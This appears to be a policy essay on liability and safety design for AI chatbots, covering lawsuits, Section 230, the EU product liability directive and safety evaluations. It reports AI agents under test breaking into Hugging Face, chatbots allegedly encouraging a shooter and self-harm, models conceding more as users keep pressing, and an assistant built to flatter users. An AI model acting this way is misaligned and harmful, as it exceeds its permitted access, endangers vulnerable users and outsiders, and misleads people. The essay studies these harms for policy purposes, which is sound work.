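Shooting victims cannot protect themselves by using a chatbot carefully. A lawsuit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the man who carried out the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss the lawsuit, arguing that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

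American law does not normally require one person to protect strangers from another, though there are exceptions for some relationships. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's highest court held that a therapist may have to protect someone whom a patient threatens, but a Florida appeal court declined to follow it in 1991. Florida law does recognise a duty when a defendant's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk to others, which may give the plaintiff a better argument. Whether OpenAI should have called the police is a separate question from whether it should have trained ChatGPT not to help plan an attack. Unlike a duty to train the model carefully, a duty to report would require the company to watch its users closely and would expose many people who were only angry or writing fiction.

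Criminal punishment and civil damages can apply to the same event, so an attacker's guilt does not settle what an AI company owes. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes the case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who entered the grounds of a royal residence with a crossbow after a Replika companion encouraged his plan to kill the Queen. The judge found that the encouragement was part of the reason for his crime, but did not focus on Replika's liability. For crimes committed by AI agents, Krook wants criminal penalties for users who knowingly bypass safeguards, and wants developers to be liable too when the risk is to the general public.

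### When the company cannot pay

Damages help a victim only if the defendant can pay them. Suppose the maker of a companion app goes bankrupt with $30 million in assets. That would cover five awards the size of K.G.M.'s, but secured lenders are usually paid before injured people.

The prospect of bankruptcy also weakens the incentive to prevent harm. If the same company might cause $500 million in harm, it still has only $30 million to lose, and may reasonably decide that an expensive precaution isn't worth it. Small companies, such as Nomi with its seven staff, are most likely to be in this position. Lawmakers can require such companies to carry insurance or to meet design duties before anyone is hurt. Courts can also let victims sue the developer of the underlying model, as Garcia tried to do with Google, though that is fair only if the developer could have reduced the risk.

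### The EU's revised product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier to sue over software by expressly treating it, including AI, as a product. It replaces a 1985 directive and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

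Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and may presume a defect or a causal link if one is likely but the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove. These powers could matter a great deal in chatbot cases, since a family cannot inspect a model's training.

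The directive differs from American law on several points that concern users:

| | California | Revised EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Can terms of use exclude liability for injury? | Sometimes, but not for fraud or gross negligence | No |
| What if the victim was also at fault? | Damages fall in proportion | A court may reduce damages or refuse them |
| What if someone else also contributed? | Can reduce what each company owes for pain and distress | Does not reduce what the company owes the victim |
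| Are punitive damages available? | Yes, for malice, oppression or fraud | The directive does not provide for them |

The rule on the victim's fault gives users some reason to take care. The directive's recitals, which explain its aims, cite the example of someone who negligently fails to install a safety update. But they also say that a company must allow for lapses of concentration and the foreseeable behaviour of children, and that warnings cannot make a defective product safe.

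If the 15-year-old using the companion app lived in the EU, she could sue the app's maker, and possibly the model's developer as the maker of a defective component. Either could be liable for the full amount. A court might reduce her damages if she had lied about her age. Her mother's failure to take the phone away would probably count as a third party's omission, which does not reduce what the companies owe her. She would still have to show that the app was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and that her injury came at least partly from this defect and not only from her existing unhappiness.

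## How far the internet comparison fits AI

State prosecutors already treat AI companies much as they treated social media companies. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims in the eight states' October lawsuits against OpenAI resemble those that Meta had settled in August. Vykhrest (2025), a former member of TikTok's safety team, argues in *What the AI Safety Debate Can Learn from the Techlash* that AI companies face problems that platforms spent two decades learning to handle, and should build safety in from the start.

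The argument from history is that advice to families achieved little online, so AI policy should begin with design. The claim that people stop checking doesn't depend on this comparison, because there is direct evidence from AI. Anthropic's testers approved dangerous commands from an AI agent. The claim that companies can protect users instead relies more on the comparison, and AI differs from social media in several ways that affect what a company can do.

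### The company's own system writes the reply

When Congress chose to rely on families in 1996, online services carried messages that other people had written, and nobody could read them all first. A chatbot company runs the system that produces the replies, so it can test and filter them before anyone sees them. It may also lack the legal shield that Section 230 gives platforms.

Lawfare notes that the law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as a provider of it. The usual argument against protecting chatbots is therefore short:

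1. The immunity covers only information that someone else provided.
2. A company that helps to create information is a provider of it.
3. A chatbot company helps to create its chatbot's replies.
4. Therefore the immunity does not cover those replies.

Chris Cox, who co-wrote Section 230 as a congressman, reached this conclusion about ChatGPT in 2023, according to *This 1996 Law Protects Free Speech Online* (Brown, 2026). Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar at a Supreme Court hearing, GZERO Media reports. *What AI Companies Can Learn From Social Media’s Tribulations* (Carozza and Nossel, 2025) finds that legal experts largely agree.

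The third premise is the disputed one. A user who manipulates a chatbot into writing a libel has arguably helped to create it, and Brown cites the law professor Eric Goldman, who suggests that courts may come to treat the user and the model as co-creators. Collin Walke, a data-privacy lawyer, told Fortune (2025) that courts have tended to extend the immunity as far as they can. Senator Ted Cruz blocked a bill by Senator Josh Hawley that would have excluded AI from the immunity. Brown opposes such a blanket exclusion because some small companies would withdraw useful tools rather than risk being sued. The law professor Eugene Volokh objects that immunity would leave a person libelled by a chatbot with nobody to sue.

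The main question was still open in August 2026, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). A federal court in California has let a platform that used AI to moderate posts keep its Section 230 immunity. In March 2026, the same court rejected Meta's Section 230 defence in a case where Meta's AI had allegedly helped to write advertisements, though it later dismissed the case under securities law, as Eric Goldman's blog (2026) explains. Quinn Emanuel's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026) finds that courts have generally decided lawsuits over chatbots on negligence, product design or defamation without discussing Section 230.

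The contrast with social media is also shrinking. One federal appeals court ruled in 2024 that Section 230 did not protect TikTok's recommendations to a child, though other courts disagree. In August 2026, the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal a judge's decision to deny it immunity. Cope (2026) warns in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech* that this will mean long and costly lawsuits. Some services now both host users' posts and generate content. On X, for example, the chatbot Grok answers questions about whether users' posts are authentic.

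Two courts have disagreed about whether a company may rely on readers to check what its AI writes. In May 2025, a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in a case about accusations that ChatGPT had invented against Mark Walters, an American radio host. It did so partly because ChatGPT's warnings meant that no reasonable reader would take the answer as fact. The journalist who received the answer had checked it and never published it. A year later, a Munich court issued a preliminary injunction against Google, whose AI search summaries had falsely linked two publishers to scams. Bastian (2026) reports that the court rejected Google's argument that users could check the results themselves. Google has said it will appeal, according to ASIS International.

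The Georgia court's reasoning works for a single reader who has seen the warnings and has a professional habit of checking, but it works poorly for a search engine because some of its millions of readers will not check, and the publishers cannot make them.

This difference strengthens the case against relying on user vigilance, because the company's own system writes the words and the company can change how it writes them. It also changes how liability restricts free speech, since a chatbot company that fears liability makes its model refuse requests, while a platform deletes what its users wrote.

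### A safeguard that can change between answers

A private account works the same way every time if the company has built it properly, and a one-hour session limit on a chatbot can be just as dependable. But a chatbot's response when a girl mentions hurting herself is largely a tendency the developer has trained into the model, and it can fail even after working many times.

Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave four small open models 876 harmful requests, each 20 times, under varying randomness settings. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests got inconsistent responses, such as a refusal on one run and an answer on another. In the model that Larsen examined most closely, copyright requests accounted for much of the inconsistency, while responses to the 15 self-harm requests were very stable. Larger models may vary less.

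Even rare failures add up, though. If a model responds safely 99% of the time and a user raises a dangerous subject 50 times, the chance of at least one unsafe reply is about 40%, assuming the replies are independent. In practice they are not, because the model reads the earlier conversation before it answers. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (Salmani and Lewis, 2026) found that three open models gave fewer safe answers as a user kept pressing them. The paper suggests that one concession by a model makes another more likely.

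OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* (August 2025) that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long conversations. For example, ChatGPT might recommend a suicide hotline at first but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards should have prevented.

OpenAI has since reported progress. *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that the company's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reported a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but did not give the starting score. A score of 95% cannot rise by 50%, so the later test was presumably harder or measured something else. OpenAI still called the problem "a difficult, long-term challenge".

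Length is only part of the difficulty. In *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants*, Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether models notice distress that a user reveals gradually. They wrote a 21-message conversation about everyday tasks, such as cooking pasta and replying to a friend, and added five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse, such as poor sleep and poor appetite. One version put all five signs in the last message, and the other spread them through the conversation. Community mental health workers had decided how strongly a model should respond by the end of the conversation.

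| Model | Met the standard, signs together | Met the standard, signs spread out | At least suggested support, signs spread out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 97% | 87% | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68% | 59% | 91% |
| GPT-5.5 | 59% | 3% | 71% |
| Grok 4.3 | 41% | 3% | 31% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 39% | 6% | 68% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 26% | 4% | 57% |

Both versions were the same length, so the drop comes from spreading out the signs. The last column shows that some models did better than their scores against the standard suggest. GPT-5.5, for example, usually mentioned support, but seldom as firmly as the workers wanted. The researchers tested the models with reasoning switched off and without the instructions, filters and memory that an app would add, so ChatGPT may do better than GPT-5.5 did here. A Claude model graded the replies and could have favoured the other Claude models. However,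 one researcher scored 80 replies without knowing which version they came from, and those scores closely matched the Claude model's.

A separate safety check may weaken less over a long conversation than the model's own training does. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) describes a check that did not perform significantly worse in conversations of 11 to 18 turns than in those of up to 10. Even 18 turns is far shorter than a three-hour conversation with an AI companion.

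All this weakens the case for safe defaults where the default is a trained tendency. But vigilance is not a better alternative, because a user is also unlikely to notice a danger that builds up slowly. The 15-year-old would be better protected by trained caution combined with a safeguard outside the model, such as a session limit that applies regardless of how the model has been behaving.

### Uses that the developer cannot list

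A company that builds on a general-purpose AI model knows its customers and can write the model's instructions, whereas a shop that advertises on Instagram may know its customers well but cannot rewrite the feed they see. The model's developer cannot list every use in advance, since the same model might draft contracts in one product and act as a teenager's companion in another.

In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) show how much a deployer can do with this knowledge. They simulated 32,555 conversations between teenagers and 18 chatbots and scored the replies against criteria clinicians had helped write. In about half the conversations, they added instructions that a deployer could write in a few minutes. These said that the user was 13 to 17 and told the chatbot, among other things, to encourage support from trusted people and avoid romance and emotional dependence.

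The instructions cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%, and failures on emotional dependence from 54% to 15%. But chatbots still failed to respond properly to indirect signs of suicide risk in 52% of the relevant cases. They also gave way more often under pressure. Without the instructions, a simulated teenager who pushed back against a refusal raised failures on mental health diagnosis, medication and drug misuse by 10 to 12 percentage points, and the instructions reduced this effect without removing it. (The overall rates count a chatbot as failing a criterion if it failed in any version of a scenario, so a single conversation would go wrong less often.)

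A deployer can therefore fix some problems by telling the model what to avoid, but whether the model recognises indirect signs of danger seems to depend more on the developer. The history of the internet is a poor guide to dividing this work between them, because one company usually controlled the whole service.

The difference matters less when people use a general-purpose assistant directly. Peart and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 2,000 British adults in which 37% had used a chatbot for their mental health or wellbeing, and two thirds of those had used an assistant such as ChatGPT. The developer of such an assistant is also its deployer, and may learn only from the conversation that a user is distressed. The difference weakens the idea that one company can do all the work of preventing harm, but it doesn't shift more of that work back to users.

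### When the user is the danger

Internet safety lessons taught people who might be harmed how to protect themselves, but an AI user may be the one causing the harm. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said that AI-assisted attacks had increased markedly since September, the news site CyberScoop reported. Attackers were using cheap open models or buying illicit access to commercial ones. Vigilance by these users doesn't protect their victims, because an attacker who heeds the warning that AI makes mistakes will check its work and attack more effectively.

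The victims are outsiders who never agreed to any terms of use and have no settings to change. In April 2026, a California judge ordered OpenAI to keep a man's account blocked after his ex-girlfriend alleged that he had used ChatGPT to harass her, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026) describes a class action accusing Grok's maker of failing to prevent thousands of sexual images of people who had not consented, and even someone who never used Grok could have appeared in one.

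These cases strengthen the argument against relying on user vigilance, but they also call for mandatory limits where defaults would usually be preferred. Defaults respect the user's right to choose, but that right shouldn't let an attacker switch off a protection for his victims. The developer needs limits that the attacker cannot change, and a way to detect misuse and close accounts. Social media offers a partial precedent, since blocking adult strangers from messaging children also restricts one user to protect another.

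Outsiders can still do something to protect themselves. The NCSC judged that the attacks were faster and cheaper but not of a new kind, and that good security practice would have stopped nearly all of them. Much of that practice, such as automatic updates, is a safe default on the victim's computers. Good security practice also works against attackers who run open-weight models, to which the developer's limits may not apply.

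Detection reduces users' privacy somewhat, as would a duty to report users. OpenAI said in August 2025 that when it detected someone planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversations, and that it might contact the police if the threat was imminent. It said it did not refer cases of self-harm to the police because people's conversations are private.

### When there is no user

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that inadequate safeguards had made the attack foreseeable. Educating the public or improving ChatGPT's default settings would not have prevented the attack, because no customer was involved. Prevention depended on the people who designed, ran and monitored the test, and on Hugging Face's security.

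The case against relying on user vigilance is complete when AI harms people who aren't using it, but the history of the internet offers little help in deciding what should replace it. Workplace safety law, which Woods and Perrin used as a model for regulating social media, is a closer comparison because it requires factory owners to look for hazards to people outside the factory as well as to workers.

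Courts will also have to decide which people are responsible. Techdirt reports that the Ninth Circuit ruled in a separate case in August 2026 that, under the federal hacking law, a person accesses a computer, not an AI agent. Identifying that person may be the hardest part when an agent chooses its own methods.

### From children to adults

Much of the evidence that vigilance fails comes from adults. The hospital employees who clicked on phishing emails were adults, as were Anthropic's testers. The evidence about changing the design of online services, and most of the laws that do so, concern children. Extending those protections to adults therefore requires a further argument, and the best one is about attention:

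1. A safe default protects people who cannot keep watching for danger.
2. Adults cannot keep watching for danger either.
3. An adult who dislikes a default can switch it off.
4. Therefore adults should start with the same defaults as children.

Such defaults would also protect teenagers who pass as adults, without any age checks.

Adults seem to face some of the same dangers. In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and that the same share showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. At 900 million weekly users, each figure would be about 1.35 million people. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a man's lawsuit alleging that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT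 Health Advice* describes a pastor's claim that ChatGPT's medical advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Both claims are unproven, and OpenAI's estimates do not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress.

Peart and colleagues describe an experiment with 1,364 American adults, some of whom were assigned an assistant designed to flatter them. After three weeks, this group was almost as inclined to seek personal advice from the assistant as from close friends and family. Most had presumably not intended this, which suggests that adults, too, can come to rely on an assistant without deciding to.

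The strongest argument against extending the defaults accepts that adults are often careless, but denies that this gives anyone else the right to decide for them:

1. A parent has the authority to make some decisions for a child.
2. Nobody has that authority over a competent adult.
3. Defaults influence people even when they are free to change them.
4. Therefore neither a company nor a government should use defaults to steer adults on matters where reasonable people differ.

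Such matters plausibly include how long to talk to a chatbot and whether it should remember the conversation. In the British survey, 66% of those who had used chatbots for their mental health found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis, though 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide. A default for everyone would also apply to more than 600 people for each one who showed signs of suicidal planning that week.

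The weak point of this argument is that a company has to start with some setting. If memory is on by default, the company has already chosen for the user, and it may have chosen the setting that keeps her talking. The company could ask each user instead, but asking about everything would bring back the problem of too many prompts.

The same default is therefore easiest to justify for adults when it barely inconveniences them and they can change it quickly, as with notifications that stay off at night. A one-hour limit on each session needs much better evidence, because it interrupts people who are using the chatbot for work or who have few other people to talk to. If adults must prove their age to lift the limit, as Adam's Law can require, it is effectively mandatory until the operator accepts the proof.

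One weakness of easily changed defaults is that an adult in a manic episode can switch off a reminder to take a break as easily as anyone else. A possible answer is to borrow from Britain's Gamstop scheme, which lets people block themselves from licensed betting sites for at least six months and doesn't let them cancel early. An adult with bipolar disorder could similarly set a limit on a chatbot while he was well and require a delay before he could remove it, so that during an episode he would be bound by a limit he had chosen himself.
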